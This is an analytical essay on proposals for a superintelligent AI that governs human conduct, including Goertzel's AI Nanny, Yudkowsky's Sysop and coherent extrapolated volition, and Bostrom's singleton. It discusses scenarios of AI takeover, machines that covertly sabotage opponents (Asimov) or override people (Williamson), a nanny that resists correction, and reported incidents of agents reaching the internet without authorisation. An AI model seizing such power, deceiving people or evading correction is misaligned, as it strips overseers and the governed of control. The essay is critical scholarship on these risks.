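# Whether a Post-Singularity AI Could Govern Human Social Conduct

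## What governing conduct would mean after a singularity

A governing AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, with the power to make and enforce rules for how people treat one another. The idea comes from the literature on superintelligence, whose writers think that AI may one day improve itself until it far exceeds human ability. Some of them hope that such a machine would stop people from harming each other. Others think that a machine with that much power would be a calamity even if it meant well. Politicians and newspapers use some of the terms in this dispute loosely, so it helps to define them and to specify how much of human behaviour the machine would govern.

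### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) gave the argument its usual form. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought that people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in a later transcript, *The Intelligence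 Explosion Is Happening Now*.

An explosion also requires the difficulty of improving AI to grow more slowly than the ability to improve it. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor twice as able as itself. If each further doubling requires the same amount of work, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and in theory the whole endless series fits within four years. If each doubling instead requires twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes two years and the pace never increases. Nobody can yet measure how difficulty and ability grow relative to each other over the range that matters.

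Recent versions of the argument rely as much on the number of AI workers as on their intelligence. GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote it with scientists from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, including Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark. Only thousands of people now do research and development (R&D) on the most advanced AI. Automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of the software at once.

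In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the hardware available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the number of copies a given amount of hardware can run grows about tenfold a year. Together, these trends could make the AI workforce grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If the AI trend continues up to and past the point where machines do as much research as people, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that a century's worth of technological progress would arrive in under ten years. This is an extrapolation, and they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

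Hinton and his co-authors also call an explosion far from certain. Olson reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) that they name several things that could prevent it, including limits on computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025 and described a more basic disagreement about what the use of AI in AI research means. Some observers take it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

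The speed of such a change is one reason somebody might want a ruler that acts faster than a human government. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Human brains and institutional calendars would keep their old pace, so they compare the situation to a century of ordinary change during which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. If a parliament took two years to ban a new weapon, the weapon would by then have spread as far as it would in twenty years at the ordinary pace.

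### Singularity, superintelligence and alignment

The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI improves itself so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. An intelligence explosion would take place largely inside AI laboratories and their data centres, and "singularity" refers to its effects on life everywhere else. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes the future past that point as "very hazy".

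Nobody can foresee which inventions would follow a singularity, or in what order, but it is still possible to reason conditionally about government after one. For example, if a machine enforces a rule, someone or something must have chosen the rule, and the machine must have some way to identify who breaks it.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. The first could be true without the others. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds it generally plausible that a system superb at AI research would still be slowed in other fields where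 data are hard to collect. Human conduct may well be such a field, since collecting evidence about how people live under a rule means waiting while they live under it.

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This breadth matters for government, because a machine that outdid every mathematician but could not understand a quarrel between neighbours would not qualify. Superintelligence is also more demanding than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means human-level ability across the full range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* distinguishes this sense of "superintelligence" from US President Donald Trump's use of the word for artificial intelligence in general.

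Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers, or the people it affects, want it to pursue. Those two groups may want different things, so an AI that suits its makers perfectly may hardly suit the people it governs. In 1959, Good advised giving machines the aim of serving human beings, which leaves open whose wishes count when people disagree.

The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold see two difficulties here. The first is the "getting started" problem: people have to tell the machines what to aim for, although they are confused about their own ideals and different communities hold different ones. The second, the "destination" problem, arises if people succeed. Humans treat each other rather badly, so a safe superintelligence would have to behave better than they do, and it might well discourage lapses that people now take for granted. Price and Vold ask whether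 anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", even one whose fences nobody notices.

### Social conduct and the three mandates

Social conduct is how people treat one another, including violence, fraud, speech, family life and manners. Governing it is different from running an economy or winning a war. An AI could set steel production and interest rates while people went on insulting, deceiving and forgiving each other as before. It could also win a war without changing how people on either side treat their neighbours.

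The boundary between administration and governing social conduct is not perfectly clean. Price and Vold imagine an AI that allocates resources in a health system more fairly and efficiently than people do. That looks like administration, but it would also take away some of senior doctors' current discretion. To extend their example, a doctor would lose the chance to move a friend's mother up the list, and such a favour is social conduct.

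Governing also means more than giving good advice, because people can ignore advice. Government by AI need not cover the whole planet. A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is only one form it could take.

Much depends on how far the machine's authority reaches, and there are three mandates to consider.

- Under a narrow mandate, the AI may stop only acts that could cause mass death or the collapse of civilization. It would intervene against someone who was preparing to release an engineered virus.
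- A criminal-law mandate adds the enforcement of the ordinary criminal law. The AI would also stop a burglary.
- A broad mandate extends to everyday behaviour, including conduct that is now legal. Price and Vold suggest a candidate: people might lose the freedom to discriminate in favour of their own tribes, much of which no law forbids.

An argument for a narrow mandate need not support a wider one. The obvious case for a narrow mandate is that one successful attack by one person could kill millions, which no court can repair afterwards. A society can survive many burglaries, compensate the victims and put the burglars on trial, so anyone who wants a machine to enforce the whole criminal law needs a further reason, perhaps that victims deserve better protection than the police now give them. That reason does not support a broad mandate. Legislatures have already decided that burglary is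 wrong and published the rule, but they have made no such decision about most favouritism among friends, so a machine that suppressed it would be writing the law as well as enforcing it.

The strength of an objection also depends on which conduct the AI would govern. For example, people's deep disagreement about right and wrong is a serious reason to keep an AI out of manners and family life, but a weak argument against letting it stop someone from starting a plague.

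The broad mandate is somewhat plausible because what the law forbids changes over time. Price and Vold point out that people once had the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants, and they count the loss of those freedoms as progress. Some of what is legal today may look just as bad in a century. But people made the earlier changes themselves, after long argument, and under a broad mandate the AI could make the next ones.

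### Ability, effects and permission

To be able to govern conduct, an AI would have to arrive at rules, detect breaches, predict what people will do and get them to comply, while remaining correctable. The effect on society is a separate question, since an AI might prevent every assault and still leave people timid, resentful or out of practice at settling their own disputes. Whether such control would be permissible is a moral question, because a superintelligence might be able to prevent every lie without having the right to prevent any.

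Even if an AI could not achieve total control over human conduct, the moral question would remain, because a failed attempt could do great damage. The effects on society bear on whether control is permissible, but they may not settle it. Some philosophers object to domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere arbitrarily, even when the holder never uses that power and life under it is pleasant.

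Except where misalignment is itself the issue, the rest of this report assumes that the AI pursues the goals its makers gave it. If it ruled for its own ends instead, hardly anyone would defend its rule, and its hostility would obscure the difficulties inherent in governing. The goals may still be bad or badly stated. Price and Vold mention King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The makers may be the wrong people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger. They also reject the common view that an aligned AI could simply be left to solve humanity's remaining problems, since some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion.

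The assumption is not a forecast either. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their most advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known real-world harm. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation.

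### The state of AI in late 2026

As of late November 2026 no superintelligence exists, and experts disagree about how near an intelligence explosion is. Stan reports that a September paper by Hinton and his co-authors cited tentative extrapolations on which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. METR, a non-profit research group, examined Anthropic from the inside and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence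 that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check the conclusion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that by the end of that year AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli replied that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and cannot show that superintelligence would follow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws on OpenAI's and Google's data about their own use of AI and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their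 AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, before METR's report, gives much longer timelines. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050; the median for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. The survey defined AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour, a demanding standard that still falls short of superintelligence.

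## Proposals for rule by a superintelligent AI

The main proposals for a governing AI differ in what conduct the AI may stop, what powers it holds, who sets its goals and how its rule ends. Most come from people who wanted protection against dangerous technology and had little interest in regulating manners or family life. Two earlier science fiction stories describe how a machine with a harmless-sounding task might end up running people's lives.

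### Two stories about benevolent machines

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor builds robots to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. Since nearly everything people do can hurt them, the robots take over all the work and stop people from driving or doing anything else risky. They treat unhappiness as a harm too, and cure it with brain surgery. The inventor tries to destroy the robots and fails. Their broad mandate has no end date and comes from one man's short instruction, which he can no longer withdraw.

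In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy and may not let humanity come to harm. Small errors appear in their plans, such as a surplus of steel and a late canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines make these errors on purpose, so that people who oppose them lose jobs and influence. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, and they keep quiet about their methods because the truth would upset people. Calvin thinks the arrangement may be wonderful.

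The stories suggest checking each later proposal by asking how far a machine with enough power would go if it took the proposal's goal literally, though they cannot show what a real AI would do.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI that would keep dangerous technology under control while people worked out how to bring about a good singularity. He came to the idea reluctantly because he hates bosses and bureaucracies. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

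The machine would be more intelligent than people by about as much as people are more intelligent than apes. That is a large gap for something he calls mildly superhuman, and Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, class such a nanny as a form of superintelligence. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and in physical places. It would also control a huge number of robots, with links to self-driving cars, robot factories and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its software would contain an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve them. Goertzel listed seven goals for its builders to program in:

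- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water and housing;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
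- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- a mandate to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

The inhibition against unpopular actions is the closest thing on the list to a vote, but the nanny would have to predict what people would oppose because nobody would vote. The rule also protects only large majorities, so it would not stop the nanny from breaking up a small, unpopular sect if most people did not mind.

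After 200 years, the nanny would hand power to a second, stronger machine rather than return it to people. Goertzel hopes that two centuries of research under the nanny's protection would teach people what kind of machine should succeed it. He calls the 200-year limit somewhat arbitrary and suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems are still unsolved. Repeated renewals could extend its rule indefinitely. The later paper *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a nanny that holds off the singularity forever.

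His argument for building the temporary version has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off the dangers.
4. A nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a full, good singularity.
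5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the last premise a value judgement and the other four likely but uncertain factual claims. He concludes that trying to build a nanny is probably a good idea. The first premise must mean that human institutions cannot halt technology, since the nanny is meant to halt parts of it. He supports this premise by examining the alternatives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has proposed giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but slow government agencies would have to enforce the choice. The computer scientist Bill Joy wanted to give up far more, but Goertzel expects that if the United States stopped developing AI and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity.

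These premises make a reasonable case for some kind of worldwide control over the most dangerous technologies. They do not apply to theft or cruelty, and they justify choosing an AI nanny over stronger human institutions only if those institutions cannot improve quickly enough.

### Objections to the nanny

Goertzel answered many objections, some more convincingly than others. Some people thought the AI nanny would be too hard to build, and he replied that it was possible within a couple of decades, given an effort like the Manhattan Project. He expected little trouble in giving an AI the right goals if its design included explicit goals, and more trouble if its builders poorly understood its inner workings. Today's most capable systems look more like the harder case, because developers train large neural networks on data and can't just write in a list of seven goals.

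Another complaint was that the nanny might rewrite its goals and become a dictator. He replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, which an AI need not share. He also rejected Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal-directed AI would seek resources and power, saying it applies only to an AI with rivals of similar strength. That reply is weak, because more resources help with almost any goal, including the abolition of disease, and people who might switch the nanny off are an obstacle even if they are much weaker than it is. A nanny could therefore keep its original goals and still gather more power than its builders expected.

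Goertzel acknowledged more openly that the goals themselves could be mistaken. Nobody can state such goals precisely, and an AI strongly inhibited from changing them might refuse a correction. The instruction to be open-minded should help, but he admitted that the AI could misinterpret it too. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch.

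The builders might also secretly program the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel thought fear would deter them, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them to get it. But this would work only until the nanny was running, since its robots could then protect the builders. He also suggested building it through an open, international and democratic process, which is a better safeguard but requires much more cooperation.

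He conceded that the nanny would need something like a world government. Either one party would install the nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. Turchin and colleagues think this doesn't solve the main problem of how the AI would get its power. If one country's AI shut down AI projects in another, that could be an act of war, and a country that saw it coming might launch a nuclear strike first. They think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions, although a visible disaster with a weaker AI might persuade most countries to give up some sovereignty.

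The most damaging objection is to the premise that a nanny is easier to build than a fully friendly AI. According to Turchin and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that making a nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel believes the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and a nanny that does not redesign itself would avoid this. But its builders would still have to choose good goals, make sure it understood them, and keep it willing to accept correction. An error in any of these would be a disaster in a machine that controlled the world's robots, even if it could not improve itself. The premise is true only if self-improvement accounts for most of the difficulty, and nobody has shown that it does.

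Turchin and colleagues respond by considering weaker versions of Goertzel's AI nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. An international project could instead build a large system that relied more on stored knowledge than on flexible thinking, or a network of narrow AIs could act as police. They also mention an "AI king", a human mind copied into a computer and run at high speed, which they admit would be controversial. Most of these systems would be easier to control than Goertzel's but worse at governing. The surveillance network, for example, could recognise forbidden AI projects but could not tell an assault from a boxing match.

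### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), described a much more powerful ruler that would interfere less. In his Sysop Scenario ("sysop" is short for "system operator"), a friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system.

Yudkowsky's Sysop would control the use of physical objects the way a computer's operating system controls the use of memory. When a program tries to overwrite memory that belongs to another program, the operating system blocks it and returns an error. In Yudkowsky's example, a man who dislikes interference could use his own matter however he pleased, but if he tried to build a laser from it and point it at someone else's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds like a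 child's fantasy, and offered it only to show that a ruler can be all-powerful without being intrusive.

The Sysop, which he called "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself", would do whatever people asked within certain citizenship rules. Nobody could use it to kill someone, take more than a fair share of the solar system's resources, or copy another person's mind into a computer and upgrade it against that person's will.

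Yudkowsky preferred one superintelligent ruler to many because of a problem he found in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in separate communities called polises. If each polis had its own superintelligent AI and attack were easier than defence, a single aggressive AI could conquer everyone who lacked strong enough protection. He compares waiting for such an AI to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had an independent one-in-52 chance of being an aggressor, the probability that a hundred of them would all be peaceful is (51/52)^100, or about 14%. If defence were easier, the ruler of one polis could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could stop it.

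The card comparison holds only if peaceful AIs cannot join together to stop an aggressor. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of many AIs that could police one another because their combined intelligence would greatly exceed that of any rogue member. The danger of a torturer behind unbreakable walls is harder to answer, but it also applies to the Sysop, because a Sysop that went wrong would have all of human space behind its walls.

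Yudkowsky wanted the AI, not its programmers, to decide whether there should be a Sysop at all. The programmers would give it the right kind of concern for people, and it would work out whether a single ruler had better consequences than several independent civilizations. If it concluded that people who hate being ruled would suffer more than the victims of the worst civilizations, it should leave the civilizations separate.

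Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario has no end date. Even if the Earth became a refuge for people who refused advanced technology, he expected the Sysop to remain there unobtrusively to make sure that nobody abused an artificial mind on a home computer. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) instead imagined a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background like the laws of nature, and vanishes when nobody needs it. He described himself as strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

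But he said he was barred from programming this preference into an AI. By then he wanted an AI's goals to come from coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. The disappearing ruler was therefore his personal guess about what humanity would choose, and the AI would not be obliged to disappear.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that a goal built from everyone's wishes is still one its makers chose, and that many people would see an attempt to put an AI in charge of the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it. This answers the charge of selfishness well but does not address consent, because a person given an equal share may still object that nobody asked them whether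 to divide the pie.

### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes rule by one power more generally. A singleton stands at the top of its world order and has at least two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its territory, including taxation and the allocation of land. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code whose followers favour each other so strongly that everyone adopts it. People living under a singleton could set its goals themselves or through elected representatives.

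A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom points out that it could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone. It need not share the tendency of large human bureaucracies to be rigid, micromanage and expand their own powers. However, a ruler that nobody notices is not necessarily restrained, as shown by Asimov's Machines, which ruined careers while remaining nearly invisible.

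The advantage of any singleton is that it can solve coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but nobody can make the others do so. In an arms race, for example, each country builds weapons because it fears that its rivals will and no higher authority can enforce an agreement, so they all end up poorer and in more danger. Bostrom also describes a race to colonise space that would burn up shared resources, and the possibility that one state or small group could use a decisive technological lead to harm everybody else. A singleton could also prevent evolution from leading to a terrible outcome for humanity, by changing which traits help people to survive and have descendants.

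The same concentration of power makes a bad singleton especially dangerous. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, its citizens may emigrate, and new technology may arrive from abroad. Reformers can also imitate better-run societies. Bostrom observes that a singleton would have none of these correctives, because no society would exist outside its control. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce the danger, but one that turned bad could abolish them. It might also last forever, if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge.

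Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because of the historical trend from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. But large empires have also broken up, and he noted that better encryption could make a centralised singleton harder to form.

### The supersingleton

Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that humanity may have no good alternative to rule by a machine. Dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars have suggested that states should become a little less liberal and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres objects that the same spread of destructive power is undermining states' ability to enforce the law, so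 they may be too weak to do so. Torres concludes that the only escape that seems plausible now is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract".

Torres starts from a premise similar to Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology might make the devastation of civilization almost certain under present forms of government. Unlike Bostrom, Torres doubts that states can save themselves through mass surveillance. But Torres moves too quickly from the weakness of today's states to the need for a superintelligence. New technology can strengthen the police as well as criminals, and the networks of narrow AIs that Turchin and colleagues describe might let states keep up.

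In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, real or imagined, by which people accept a ruler's authority in return for protection. Thomas Hobbes based his version on the fact that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so everyone has reason to want a common protector. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would make it easier for the weak to kill the strong than it was when Hobbes wrote in 1651. But Hobbes's ruler also depended on his subjects for taxes and soldiers. A superintelligence with its own robots would need neither, so people would have little to bargain with once it was in power and would have to settle the terms before they built it. They would also need it to keep the agreement even though no one could force it to. Torres therefore treats the supersingleton as a new reason to give priority to the control problem, the problem of making sure that a greater-than-human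 AI improves human well-being.

### The mandate behind each proposal

Goertzel's argument supports a narrow mandate, because the dangers he describes all come from technologies that could cause enormous destruction. His list of goals goes further. One goal is to help abolish involuntary death, which would give the AI a reason to stop murders and drunk driving. If it interpreted the goal as Williamson's robots would, it would also stop mountaineering, since climbers who fall do not die voluntarily. The climbers' main protection would be the AI's inhibition against doing what a strong majority opposes. Turchin and colleagues also list crime prevention among the benefits of a future that would probably include an AI nanny, and preventing crime already amounts to a criminal-law mandate.

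The Sysop would enforce something close to criminal law from the start. Yudkowsky's citizenship rules forbid killing, taking other people's resources and interfering with their minds, but leave people free to insult or neglect each other. Unlike today's criminal law, they also protect artificial minds.

Bostrom defines a singleton by its power, not by what it does with that power, so a singleton has no particular mandate. His nearly invisible machine that guarantees security could work under a narrow mandate or a criminal-law one. A singleton that changed the course of human evolution by influencing who had children, and how many, would need a broad mandate because it would be regulating family life.

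Preventing the small-group attacks that concern Torres, such as bioterrorism, would at first require only a narrow mandate. But if states can no longer enforce the law, somebody has to take over ordinary policing. The supersingleton would be the obvious candidate, and its mandate would then expand to crimes such as burglary.

None of the four authors proposes giving an AI the control over private life that Williamson's robots have. But a machine that could find a secret laboratory in any basement could also listen to every family quarrel, and only its goals would keep it from intervening.

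## Choosing the rules

People disagree about what rules a governing AI should enforce, and their views change over time. An AI that permanently enforced the majority opinion of 1800 would still be enforcing some appalling laws today. Price and Vold describe this as the "getting started" problem. The AI's makers could write the rules themselves, defer to experts, consult the public, or tell the AI to work out what people would want after much more thought.

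### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for having the AI work out the rules is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A respects his decision but leaves him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, which is box B.

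Under the proposal, the AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict what they would wish for under four conditions:

- They knew more, as in the case of the boxes.
- They thought faster and better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might see a much simpler one after another week's thought.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI should disregard his wish to kill.
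- They had grown up farther together. People change by living and arguing with each other, so the AI would have to predict those exchanges too.

The AI should be more cautious about its predictions when they involve spread, muddle or distance. Spread is unpredictability. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes immediately, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

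The AI would then look for wishes that many people share, though a strong and settled wish among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. The scheme favours a narrow mandate over a broad one, because a ban on releasing a plague would easily get enough agreement and a rule about table manners usually would not.

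However, Yudkowsky changed his mind about these weightings while writing the essay. He came to regard them as features of a pleasant world to live in, but thought the first version of the system might have to leave them out because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' design with something better. An AI built on the revised plan might therefore start without this protection against meddling.

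Where people's wishes diverge, the AI is supposed to leave the options open and wait for them to decide. If its predictions become too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

### Objections to extrapolation

People's extrapolated wishes may not converge. Yudkowsky expects considerable agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side in a feud wants to harm a different enemy, while people who love everyone want the same thing wherever they live. This argument is reasonable for feuds but applies less well to disputes such as how much liberty to give up for equality, where both sides may know the same facts and wish each other well. Yudkowsky admits that even one person could develop in different directions, and that these possible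 future selves would probably write different AIs. He also accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case he thinks the programmers could try another plausible definition of "want", though he calls this dangerous. If a first design fails, he wants them to rethink their whole strategy before trying again, and he would allow about three tries in all.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. An ordinary poll records quick answers to fixed questions. A deliberative poll surveys people before and after they study an issue and discuss it. Some online platforms instead search for statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Each method gives a reasonable but different picture of what the public wants. Revel and Pénigaud would use these pictures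 to help people understand each other, not to make binding decisions. If they are right, a more intelligent machine could not discover humanity's true wish, because the answer would depend partly on the method its makers chose. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he writes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

Convergence would not guarantee a decent outcome either. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then vote to exclude them, or to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture artificial minds. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the system to prevent it, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He would rather rely on a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and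 answers only yes or no.

That judge would have a very difficult job. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because of changes people now regard as moral progress. The judge would block such progress by vetoing every shocking future, but might approve a catastrophe after learning to tolerate shocks.

Everyone else could check even less. Yudkowsky wanted a few rules that people could learn and understand, but he thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. A person could therefore know a rule but not find out why the AI believed humanity would want it. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of authority between humans. He wrote that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and that he would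 not believe a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested. He exempted the AI because humans predict each other badly and have evolved a strong urge to interfere, but the people it governed could not tell from the outside whether it was any better.

Current AI gives some idea of how such predictions can mislead. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares discussions among AI-simulated citizens with a real deliberative poll. A simulated group can have the right mix of ages and backgrounds and still misrepresent the public if the model is wrong about how people's backgrounds relate to their opinions. The study also found that looking realistic, matching the population's views and having participants change their minds in response to each other are separate properties of a simulated discussion, so a simulation with one may lack the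 others. A superintelligence would presumably simulate people much better. But the researchers could check their simulations against a real poll, and no such check is possible for coherent extrapolated volition, because it concerns a discussion that never takes place.

Alternatively, people could do the reflecting themselves. *Viatopia* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that almost nobody has described a good future after superintelligence. The newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. One candidate is the "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life is. This option is useful because the makers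 would not have to settle every moral question, or ask the AI to settle them, before switching it on. People would still need rules to keep the world safe during the debate, but they agree more easily about what counts as a disaster than about how to live well. A narrow mandate could cover those rules, and people could decide through the reflection whether to extend it.

### Where written rules run out

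Even when people agree on a rule, they can disagree about what it covers. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that every general rule has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where somebody has to decide by considering more than the meaning of the words. His critic Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. His example was a working army truck that local people put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but the people who wrote the rule probably did not mean to ban it.

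The park authorities could add exceptions for memorials and ambulances, but they couldn't add exceptions for cases they hadn't thought of. After a singularity, new cases might appear faster than any legislature could discuss them. For example, a law against assault written for human bodies doesn't settle whether someone may alter a copy of another person's mind.

Short lists of principles also leave out much of what people care about. Yudkowsky supposes that everything people care about adds up to *U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅, where each term is a separate human concern such as safety, fairness or fun. A list of ten commandments would at best convey rough versions of the first ten terms. A powerful AI that pursued those ten would ignore the other 235, and might keep everyone safe at the cost of their liberty, as the robots do in "With Folded Hands". People who read a short list fill in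 the missing terms without noticing, because they already share those concerns.

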